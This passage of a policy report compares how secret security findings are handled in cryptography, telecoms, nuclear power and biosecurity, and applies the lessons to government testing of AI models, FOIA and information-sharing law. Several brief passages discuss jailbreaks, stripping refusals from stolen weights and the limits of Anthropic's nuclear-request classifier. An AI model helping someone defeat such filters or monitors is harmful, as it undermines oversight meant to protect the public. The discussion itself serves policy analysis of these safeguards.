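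A rough calculation shows why researchers will still take the result seriously. With base-2 logarithms and smaller factors ignored, the attack takes 2^(64c) operations at n = 256, so CIRG's estimate implies that c is well above 15. A version of the attack with c = 2 would take about 2^128 operations, close to the level at which cryptographers begin to worry. CIRG expects improvements soon but does not know whether any will make the standards easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break today's methods with far less work. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise concludes that the result does not break lattice-based cryptography.

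#### The cost of telling people half of it

Anthropic's two weeks of private review gave experts time to check difficult mathematics, but rumours spread before the company published its result. Elon Musk helped circulate a claim that an AI company had cracked the encryption behind online banking. Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, publicly reassured cryptocurrency owners. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that he later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left such reassurance to "random folks like me". Without revealing the algorithm, Anthropic could have said that its result did not affect current systems.

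The government's warning had a larger effect. *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (Torpey, 2026) reports that Bitcoin, which uses elliptic curves to authorise payments, fell 14 per cent after Prince's posts, from about $59,300 to $50,900. Bitcoin's owners could not tell whether the danger was real. Officials may have had no better choice, because naming the affected method would have shown other AI companies and foreign intelligence services where to look.

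That is a good reason to withhold details while people make repairs, but the repairs will take years. Another order that President Trump signed in June requires agencies to protect their most important systems by 2030 or 2031, depending on the type of cryptography, and the rest by 2035. IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret for about 16 years, at a time when few people could have rediscovered it. Several companies now have models that do advanced mathematics, and another model may find the same weakness within months. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* also raises the risk that someone could steal it from the company that found it. Officials should therefore plan for the secret to come out well before 2030.

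Secrecy also gives the NSA time to use the discovery against foreign networks. The public does not know whether officials have put the discovery through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, or whether that process would cover a mathematical method. After Dual_EC_DRBG, some users will suspect that the agency is steering them towards encryption it can read.

They are better protected against this than they were in 2006. NIST chose ML-KEM through a public competition, and independent cryptographers have attacked it for years and just examined it again. CIRG also encourages hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. An organisation can follow the NSA's advice to upgrade without relying on its assurance that the new method is safe. But many current hybrids pair ML-KEM with a 256-bit elliptic curve. If the undisclosed discovery breaks that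 curve, the owners of those hybrids are unknowingly relying on ML-KEM alone.

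## Telecoms equipment, nuclear power and virus research: three other arrangements

Cryptographers can attack a published cipher themselves, but few outsiders can read the software of a telephone network, watch a reactor crew at work or handle a dangerous virus. Governments and industries have therefore had to decide who may inspect these things and who learns the results. Britain paired a Huawei-funded laboratory with a public oversight board. American nuclear operators inspect one another confidentially, and biologists have relied on advice to authors and journals.

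### Britain's Huawei laboratory

Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, won work on a major upgrade of BT's network in 2004 and then sold to most other large British operators. Officials worried that China might use the equipment to spy on Britain or disrupt its networks. In 2010 they and the company agreed that Huawei could go on selling but would pay for a laboratory in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where vetted specialists would search its products for weaknesses.

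The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) belonged to the company it inspected. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015*, Huawei funded the centre entirely, but its main duty was to GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. Its staff needed the same clearance as intelligence officers, and its director had spent 40 years at GCHQ. Huawei supplied source code, equipment and access to its engineers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, later took over the government's side of the work and approved the list of products to examine after consulting telecoms operators.

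In 2013 a parliamentary committee called for GCHQ to play a larger role in overseeing the centre, and the government created an oversight board the following year. A GCHQ official chaired it, with a Huawei executive as his deputy. The other members came from Huawei, government departments, BT and Vodafone. If members disagreed, GCHQ had the final say. The government paid security-cleared auditors from Ernst & Young to check each year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering with the centre's budget, staffing or access to code. The audits repeatedly found no major concerns.

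### Why inspectors could not match the code

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the machine instructions that the equipment runs. The centre inspected source code, so its findings applied to a British network only if Huawei had built the binary running on that network from the same code. To check this, the centre needed to build the code itself and compare the result with the binary that Huawei shipped.

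It could not do this reliably. The board's *Annual Report 2018* reports that Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only a subset of its stored source code for the centre. When Huawei sent the code again in 2017, every new package contained more than the old one. The company's own engineers also could not build the same binary twice from the same code. After considerable work, they managed it for one of four trial products, but no British operator could install that version.

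The board's *Annual Report 2019* explains why the comparison kept failing. The machines Huawei used to build its software contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its compilers could produce different output from identical input. A mismatch could therefore result from untidy engineering or a deliberate change, and inspectors could not easily tell which.

In *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), the board concluded that the risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated", although it already knew about the missing code and the unrepeatable builds. In July 2018 it lowered this rating to "only limited assurance". The lower rating meant that the board could no longer promise that Britain was managing all the risks adequately, not that anyone had broken into a British network. The board kept that rating in its 2019 report because Huawei had made "no material progress".

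The code that inspectors could read was poor. In 2018 the centre, which had 38 staff by the end of the year, completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to operators. One evaluation compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station. The older version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a free encryption library, from four releases. Huawei had cut this to six copies in the newer version, but some of the remaining code still had ten publicly known flaws, a few dating from 2006.

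In the same product, about 11 per cent of the direct calls that copied blocks of memory broke Huawei's own rules by using unsafe functions. Some of the source code gave an unsafe function a name that marked it as safe, which could mislead anyone checking the code by eye. The board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of correcting it.

The NCSC did not believe that the defects inspectors had found were the work of the Chinese state. Huawei (2019) went further and claimed the report confirmed that its equipment had no backdoors. But the NCSC's view covered only those defects, and the inspectors could not rule out a backdoor in a binary they were unable to match to its source code.

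### How the Huawei arrangement ended

Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the board never saw a plan it found convincing. By the time of the board's *Annual Report 2020*, inspectors had matched eight builds to their source code. They also had to examine five versions of one 5G base station for four operators, because Huawei kept modifying the product. When they found critical flaws in fixed-line equipment, Huawei's repair introduced another major problem.

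The centre normally reported a flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In 2019 it delayed giving Huawei the full details of at least one flaw of national significance, so that British operators could protect themselves first. It was harder for outsiders to learn whether the centre had examined a product before operators installed it. According to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Cabinet Office*, a member of Parliament asked about the risk of evaluating 5G equipment after deployment, and a minister replied that operators' commercial plans drove the schedule and that the list of evaluated equipment was commercially sensitive.

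American sanctions then delayed some of the centre's testing tools. They applied to the centre because it was part of Huawei, so in November 2020 Huawei moved it into a separate company. The sanctions also forced Huawei to replace American components, and the NCSC doubted that inspectors could vouch for some of the redesigned products. In July 2020 the government decided to remove Huawei from British 5G networks by the end of 2027. It made this binding two years later with notices to 35 operators, according to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022).

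The board's *Annual Report 2021* recorded good progress on individual defects but no overall improvement in quality. It also disclosed that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to examine, a freedom the board considered vital. It appears to be the last report published. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, citing the Telegraph, attributes the decision to stop publishing to Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary. The government has since replaced the board with "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

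The board argued that finding so many flaws showed the arrangement was working. This is partly true, because operators learned about weaknesses they could not have found alone. But British officials had demanded proper control of software versions in 2010, and inspectors were still finding it lacking in 2019. Huawei could keep selling in the meantime, so it had limited reason to fix the problem quickly.

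### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of cooling water, and about half the reactor's core melted. A valve of the same kind had stuck open 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, where operators made a similar mistake but recovered in time. Nobody passed a clear warning to the crew at Three Mile Island.

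A presidential commission urged the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards. By the end of the year, the power companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Every company that operates an American nuclear plant belongs to the institute and pays fees to fund it. The institute collects reports of mishaps and shares the lessons, accredits training, and inspects each plant roughly every two years.

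An inspection team usually has 15 to 20 members, including engineers and managers on loan from other plants. They spend about two weeks on site, watching shifts in the control room, following maintenance crews and interviewing staff. They discuss their observations with the plant's managers as they go, then send a report to the company's chief executive, who must respond with a repair plan. The institute also gives the plant a grade from 1 (the best) to 5.

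Neither the report nor the grade is public, and the institute cannot fine a plant or close it. Instead, Joseph Rees writes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), it reveals the grades to all the chief executives at a private annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant is embarrassed in front of his peers. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. Rees took his title from the executives' belief that another serious accident anywhere could end the industry, which gave each of them good reason to care how the others ran their plants.

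Secrecy is supposed to make employees candid. A shift supervisor will probably be less willing to tell a visiting engineer that crews skip a tedious check if the remark could end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. But secrecy also prevents people living near a plant from learning its grade.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, inspects plants itself and can order them to shut down. Under an agreement with the institute, NRC staff may read its inspection reports on site but generally do not take copies. A federal court has also let the agency withhold institute reports from the public. Plants must still report to the NRC anything the law requires.

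Rees concludes that the institute's private pressure worked much better with a powerful regulator in the background. For example, the institute's inspectors had criticised Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, for years without getting its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to change much. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's president then wrote a scathing letter to the company, and its two most senior executives left soon afterwards.

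#### Did it make reactors safer?

American reactors have run much more reliably since the institute began its work. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the 2000s. Plants' output also rose from less than 60 per cent of the maximum to about 90 per cent, which would be difficult with badly maintained equipment. In *Deep Water* (2011), the national commission on the BP oil spill recommended that the offshore oil industry create a similar body.

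These figures do not show how much of the improvement the institute caused. Every operator joined at about the same time, so we cannot compare inspected American plants with uninspected ones. In the same years, the NRC tightened its rules, companies closed some troubled reactors, and operators gained experience. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman found that safety did not deteriorate, and on some measures may have improved, when regulated utilities sold plants to companies that earned money only when the reactors ran. Commercial pressure may therefore explain part of the trend.

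The institute has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had taken years, and teams from both the institute and the NRC had visited in that time without catching it. Peer inspection probably helped make American plants safer, particularly by spreading the lessons of small accidents, but inspectors from another plant can overlook the same problems as the people they inspect.

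### The H5N1 papers of 2011 and 2012

By the end of 2011, doctors had confirmed fewer than 600 human infections with H5N1 bird flu, but about three in five of those patients had died. The virus rarely passed from person to person. Two teams, under Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, showed that altered viruses carrying H5N1's main surface protein could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped fund both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

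The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that NIH administers, to read the manuscripts. The board had no power to stop publication. In December 2011 the government announced that the board had advised publishing the general conclusions but leaving out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The journals agreed to wait, provided officials found a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them, such as those watching for dangerous changes in wild viruses.

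Officials never found a workable way to share the papers only with legitimate researchers. They would have had to decide who counted as legitimate in dozens of countries, and to send the papers abroad without breaking export-control law. They also had to consider whether someone could use the Freedom of Information Act to obtain any copy the government held. Even a good scheme might have come too late, because Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September and editors and reviewers had already read the manuscripts.

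In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, mostly flu researchers and public-health officials. They preferred full publication after a delay to partial publication straight away. The American board met again at the end of March, read revised manuscripts and heard a classified briefing. This time it voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support Fouchier's. Fouchier had made clear, among other things, that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it.

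Some members thought the revisions and new evidence justified the change. Michael Osterholm, who sat on the board, complained to NIH that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted. Outsiders can't easily judge his complaint, because part of the evidence was classified. But NIH had an interest in the change, since it had paid for the research, ran the board and would otherwise have had to build the system for restricted access.

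The Dutch government further delayed publication by treating it as an export. Fouchier applied for a licence under protest and received it in late April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Flu researchers had promised to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

The episode's main fault was that the board first saw the work when the viruses already existed and the results were ready to print, so the only options left were to publish, redact or suppress them. In March 2012 the US government told its agencies to look for such risks in projects they were already funding. In 2017 it added a review of the riskiest proposals before they received money, when reviewers can still suggest a safer experiment.

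### The Paraphrase Project

Microsoft researchers had a better chance to prepare when they found a weakness in the screening of synthetic DNA. Laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, many of which compare each order with a database of dangerous genes, such as those for toxins. Most of these checks look for similar sequences. AI design tools can propose a protein that may work like a known toxin but has a quite different sequence.

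In the Paraphrase Project, which began in 2023, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used generative protein design tools to produce more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 proteins of concern on computers. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025) reports that many of the sequences passed screening. The team did not make any of the toxins, so nobody knows how many of the designs would have been harmful.

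The team treated the finding like a software flaw. It privately told government officials and the suppliers of four screening programs about it, and worked with suppliers on a repair before publishing. Once repaired, the programs caught about 72 per cent of the redesigned sequences on average, and about 97 per cent of those the researchers thought most likely to work. Some of the paper's authors worked for screening and DNA companies, so the people who had to fix the weakness had seen the evidence first-hand.

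Around 3 per cent of the most worrying designs still got through. The repair also helps only if DNA companies screen their orders, which most countries do not require by law.

*Science* published the findings but not the most hazardous data and code. Researchers who want them must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, which checks who they are and why they need the material. The data are tiered by risk, with stricter conditions for the more dangerous tiers. Microsoft gave IBBIS money to run the scheme, and the rules allow material to be released later if the danger passes. The H5N1 board wanted almost the same kind of access in 2011, but officials were trying to design it in a few months, with two finished papers awaiting publication.

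### Comparison with AI testing

| | Huawei centre | Nuclear institute | Virus and toxin research | AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Cleared staff of a laboratory that Huawei owns | Institute staff and engineers from other plants | Biosecurity board for H5N1; approved applicants for Paraphrase data | Government testers, usually with the developer's consent |
| Who pays | Huawei; the government for audits | Nuclear operators | NIH for the H5N1 board; Microsoft for Paraphrase and its access scheme | Governments for testers; developers supply models |
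| Who decides | NCSC on what to examine; ministers on a ban | Operators on repairs; the NRC on shutdowns | Authors and journals, on advice; Dutch officials on an export licence | Developers, unless a government intervenes |
| What the public learns | Detailed annual reports from 2015 to 2021 | Almost nothing about a particular plant | Full H5N1 papers; Paraphrase findings without the riskiest data | Some British results, fewer American ones, no classified threshold |
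| What went wrong | The same defects persisted for years | Inspectors missed the hole at Davis-Besse | The H5N1 review began after the experiments | Testers received some models late or not at all |

AI testers need to know whether the public gets the model they examined. The Huawei inspectors had a similar problem and could not solve it. Part of this check is easier for AI. A developer can calculate a hash of the model's weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in them changes, and testers can compare the hashes of the tested and released versions. But the developer can change the filters, the tools or the amount of computation without altering the weights, so someone would have to inspect the developer's servers to confirm what customers are using.

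The comparison with Huawei fails in other ways. Telecoms equipment is used by a few dozen known operators, who can act on a private warning, while one AI model may have hundreds of millions of users. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them in hours, whereas each base station has to be manufactured. Britain also had more power over Huawei, which needed British approval to keep selling there, than it has over American AI developers.

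Peer inspection on the nuclear model would be difficult because AI developers are direct rivals. In 1979 most American power companies had local monopolies, so an engineer visiting from another state posed little competitive threat. An engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would see secrets worth billions of dollars. Developers could more easily copy the nuclear industry's practice of sharing reports on small accidents. In 2026, UK AISI might have learned from such reports about the dangers of testing agents with internet access.

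A reactor also stays in one place for decades, so inspections every two years can track its condition. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra between July and December 2026, so inspectors on that schedule would still have been relying on a report about a model that most customers had stopped using. Nuclear inspectors also know what the NRC requires and can help a weak plant meet it, but no AI developer can be sure what would lead the US government to order another shutdown like that of Fable 5.

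Nobody can take back an open-weight model once it is released, unlike a closed one, and in this it resembles a published virus paper. The model may be more dangerous in one respect, because a reader of the H5N1 papers needs a laboratory and years of training to use them, while a model can do much of the work for its user. A developer also can't remove a dangerous skill from a model as neatly as an editor can remove a methods section from a paper, because defenders need the same skill.

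The Paraphrase team could repair screening software quietly because a few suppliers provide much of the world's supply. Thousands of separate maintainers are responsible for fixing flaws in ordinary software, so a few months of secrecy gives much less protection there.

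## What governments and developers cannot tell each other

AI developers may have to fix a model without seeing the evidence of its flaws, because the government keeps that evidence secret. The suppliers who repaired DNA screening, by contrast, had seen the designs that got past it. Officials may also have to test a model without documents that its developer is afraid to hand over.

### What officials keep secret

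A model's answer may alarm a government tester for a secret reason, even when the answer itself is not secret. Suppose a model suggests an unusual way into the control system of a gas pipeline, and the NSA knows that a foreign hacking unit plans to use the same method. If officials explained their alarm, they would reveal what they know about the unit and perhaps how they learned it. They may therefore tell the developer only that the model failed. The developer's engineers then have to guess what to fix, and if they block too many questions about pipelines, the model becomes less useful to pipeline operators.

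Even a yes-or-no verdict on whether a model is above a classified threshold reveals something about the threshold. A developer that could submit many versions of a model and get a verdict on each could gradually work out where the threshold lay. In principle, ten yes-or-no answers are enough to find a whole number between 1 and 1,000. No developer can adjust a model's ability that finely, but officials still have some reason to limit how many verdicts they give.

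The rules are stricter for nuclear weapons. The government has long read the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 as making weapon designs secret from the moment they exist, even if a private person works them out without official help. An engineer who got a model to produce a workable design might therefore be holding information they had no permission to read.

A company can ask the government to clear some of its staff, but the investigation for a top secret clearance often takes many months. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens, whom the government does not normally clear. Even a cleared engineer could not tell uncleared colleagues why a filter needed changing.

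Officials have found quicker ways to pass on secrets. In April 2013 the FBI gave scores of bank executives temporary clearances so that it could brief them on attacks on their banks' websites. Intelligence agencies also divide some reports with a "tear line". The text below the line omits sources and methods so that more people may read it. Government testers could report to developers in this form, which would give engineers more information than a verdict alone.

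### What developers hold back

A developer that explains its filters to government testers also shows them how to defeat the filters. CAISI passes findings to other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, and one of those agencies, the NSA, breaks into foreign networks. The developer cannot easily find out who has read its documents. A tester might also leave to work for a competitor.

Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly commented on the draft of the August framework. They wanted to continue A/B testing without government interference, and the White House agreed. In A/B testing, a company gives different users different versions of a product and compares the results. Some users may therefore try experimental versions that no official has examined.

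Theft of a model's weights would do more damage than a leaked document, because the thief could remove the model's refusals and run it without any filters. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, identified 38 ways of stealing weights. They concluded that companies would probably need help from national-security agencies to keep out the most capable foreign governments. Testers can reduce the risk by connecting to the model on the developer's own servers, but not when their questions are classified. Axios reported that Anthropic drew on its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services for the nuclear tests of 2024, which took place in a top secret environment.

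Developers also have reason to fear that officials will use a frank report against them. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls. No published rule appears to stop CAISI from passing what it learns to the officials who wrote the letter about Fable 5. On 9 October the President's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued a week later treat much of this reporting as voluntary. A company that reads both could reasonably consult its lawyers before telling anyone about a near-miss.

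American aviation addresses this fear by having one agency collect reports and another impose penalties. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator normally imposes no penalty. CAISI could fill NASA's role for AI, but only if the Commerce Department promised not to base export controls on what developers volunteered. Officials would be reluctant to make that promise for a truly dangerous model, just as aviation's protection excludes crimes and accidents.

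### When a company's report becomes a federal record

Anyone can use the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to request a document that a company has given to a federal agency. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer of Heron, sends CAISI a report on Heron's filters. Exemption 1 protects properly classified records, but a company's own report is usually unclassified. So Larkfield would rely mainly on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtains from outside the government.

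Two court cases largely determine what "confidential" means. The first, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), concerned an anti-nuclear group's request for safety reports that the nuclear operators' institute had voluntarily given the NRC. The D.C. Circuit ruled that an agency may withhold commercial information that a company supplies voluntarily and does not customarily make public, because companies would otherwise stop volunteering it. The court kept an older, stricter test for information that companies had to supply. Under that test, the agency generally had to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder to obtain in future.

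The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamps, and retailers objected. The court ruled that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It did not decide whether the promise is essential, so Larkfield should get one in writing. The ruling also weakens one argument for voluntary testing, because companies required to submit reports could now expect much the same protection.

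FOIA's protections against disclosure still have gaps. Since 2016, agencies have also had to foresee some harm from disclosing a record before they withhold it, and judges disagree about what that requires for commercial information. CAISI's own scores for Heron do not come from Larkfield, so Exemption 4 may not protect them unless they reveal information that came from Larkfield. FOIA's exemptions also do not entitle an agency to withhold records from Congress.

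Larkfield's secrets would be safest at the NSA, because a 1959 law, which courts read broadly, lets the agency withhold information about its activities. Developers that worry about disclosure therefore have a reason to prefer the NSA, the more secretive of the two testing bodies.

The same law could affect a request for the August framework. Only participating companies may read the framework, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large AI companies. It is unclassified and final, so neither Exemption 1 nor the exemption for internal deliberations obviously covers it. The NSA could probably still withhold its copy, but the Treasury and CISA might find it harder to withhold theirs.

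### Laws made for sharing threats

A developer can get stronger protection by sending a report to CISA as "protected critical infrastructure information", which Congress created in 2002. The public cannot obtain such a report under federal or state disclosure laws, and opponents in a civil lawsuit may not use it directly against a company that submitted it in good faith. But the developer must submit the report to the Department of Homeland Security, so one sent only to CAISI or the NSA does not qualify. The report must also concern the security of critical infrastructure. Evidence that Heron can disable a particular water pump probably meets that condition, but a general description of Heron's filters may not.

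The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers a wider range of exchanges. It protects companies from liability, including under competition law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or with each other, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains. It also exempts what they share with the government from FOIA.

Congress wrote the law before chatbots, and it fits AI badly in places. A "cyber threat indicator" can be a method of defeating a security control, but only a control that protects an information system. A jailbreak that makes Heron attack somebody else's network may not count, because it does not obviously defeat a control protecting Larkfield's network. Information about a model's help with nuclear or biological weapons falls outside the law unless it also concerns a cyber threat. Michael Daniel, who leads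 a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that the present definitions could cover much of what AI requires. He would still add new ones, for example for distillation attacks.

The law may also expire soon. It was due to end on 30 September 2025 and has since lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The latest extension runs only to 11 December 2026, which is also the final date in the stopgap spending law that President Trump signed on 2 September (Mondaq, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*).

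The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the 2015 law through 2035 and add a definition of AI. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the Senate failed to open debate on its own defence bill in July. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, has blocked a separate long-term renewal. He wants the renewal to forbid officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. No long-term renewal appears to have passed by early December.

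Daniel has seen little change among companies that already share information, but thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged others from starting. AI developers are more likely to be discouraged than banks, which have exchanged warnings for decades.

### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic and the NNSA found a way to use classified knowledge without giving it to the company. The agency supplied only a list of warning signs that Anthropic's team was allowed to read, and the company used that list to build a classifier that sorts conversations as they happen.

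Testing the classifier required another compromise. The NNSA could not reveal its secrets, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. The company therefore used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless. It generated more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. The company then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

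The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct overall. These figures imply that about 73 per cent of the test prompts were worrying. If the test had used exactly 300 prompts, the classifier would have missed about 11 of 219 worrying ones and passed all 81 harmless ones. A perfect score on only 81 harmless prompts is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 4 per cent. If Anthropic refined the classifier on the same prompts it used for the final score, the results may also overstate its accuracy.

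Even a much lower rate of false alarms would matter in real use, where almost every conversation is harmless. If ten in a million conversations were real attempts to get help with a bomb, a classifier that caught 94.8 per cent of those attempts and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the other conversations would produce nine or ten correct warnings and about 1,000 false ones.

Anthropic saw false alarms when it began monitoring part of Claude's traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations about the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Those prompts were a fairer test than the artificial ones, but Anthropic did not report how many there were or whether the classifier had flagged anyone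 who really wanted a bomb.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and security theatre. She argues that if Claude never learned nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. A working filter does not prove there was a danger, but a model that has seen no secrets might still help by gathering and explaining public information. The NNSA's year of tests should show how much Claude could do, but outsiders do not have the results.

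#### Why cyber risks are harder to filter

Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask a public chatbot how to build a nuclear weapon, so a filter can block such requests without hindering many honest users. Legitimate questions about software flaws are much harder to tell from harmful ones, as the dispute over Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 showed.

Nuclear weapon design also changes slowly, so a list of warning signs can stay useful for years. A list for cyberattacks would soon be out of date, since companies and researchers now disclose thousands of flaws a month. Such a list could also be dangerous. Anyone who read an instruction to watch for questions about the password check in a certain router would learn that the router probably has a flaw.

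Officials could instead share information about attackers, such as the internet addresses a foreign unit uses or the way it opens accounts. A developer could check its customers for these signs without learning about any secret flaw. The 2015 law was designed for exchanges much like this, but the developer would miss attackers whom intelligence agencies had not yet identified, and known attackers could change their habits.

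### Sharing among developers

A developer that discovers a new kind of jailbreak can help its rivals by warning them. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Anthropic promised to explain its nuclear classifier to the forum so that other companies could build their own with the NNSA. It is not publicly known how many have built one.

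American competition law leaves room for developers to share technical warnings. It forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrict trade, but the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break it. Technical warnings differ greatly from prices or business plans. Two developers could therefore discuss a jailbreak with little legal risk, provided they did not also discuss launch dates or prices.

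An agreement to delay releases would be much riskier. Suppose three developers found that the same jailbreak worked on all their models and agreed not to launch new ones until each had a repair. Customers would have fewer products to choose from, and a court might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which claimed that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Developers can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would sue, but a favourable answer would not stop a customer from suing.

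Competition between companies may prevent more information sharing than the law does. If a company tells competitors about a weakness it hasn't fixed, they can use that information against it with customers or officials. The Fable 5 episode has probably made this a more serious worry.

### The American request to test first

Governments can also ask developers to keep models from allies. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* identifies Politico's sources as a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.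 A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

The American official said that the government wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners. The official also said that the developers were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The first reason is sensible for a short period. If a model can find flaws in American networks, each additional group with access increases the risk of a leak. The second reason is harder to reconcile with UK AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month. Perhaps American agencies had already finished with the model, or officials had not applied the policy consistently.

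OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* and enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, respectively. According to the Greek report, which relays Politico's, the companies had to either keep models from UK AISI or risk displeasing the White House. They also knew from June's export controls that officials could turn the request into an order, since British testers are foreign nationals.

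British officials played down the effect. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, had already told a parliamentary committee that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1, but he noted that it had tested GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's launch announcement had said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to add foreign partners. This makes American pressure a more likely explanation for the refusal, though Anthropic has not confirmed it.

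On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request, and Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed the change the next day. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models but warned against assuming that any such outcome was permanent. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days and argues that the institute can no longer take early access for granted.

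OpenAI has evidently resumed sharing. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, according to OpenAI, UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. There is no public sign that Anthropic has since given the institute Mythos 5.1.

#### What joint testing would lose

If American agencies always went first, British testers would have less time before public release. In the Heron example, they would have 72 days if they started on the same day as American officials, but 42 if they had to wait until the American window closed. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after it reached selected partners, so in a launch like that, British testers who had to wait would have only those 13 days.

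The United States would lose something too. When the two institutes tested o1 together, they could correct each other's mistakes while OpenAI still had time to act. UK AISI's simulated networks have provided some of the best public evidence about more recent models. The NSA may have better tests, but it would still gain from a second team looking for different weaknesses.

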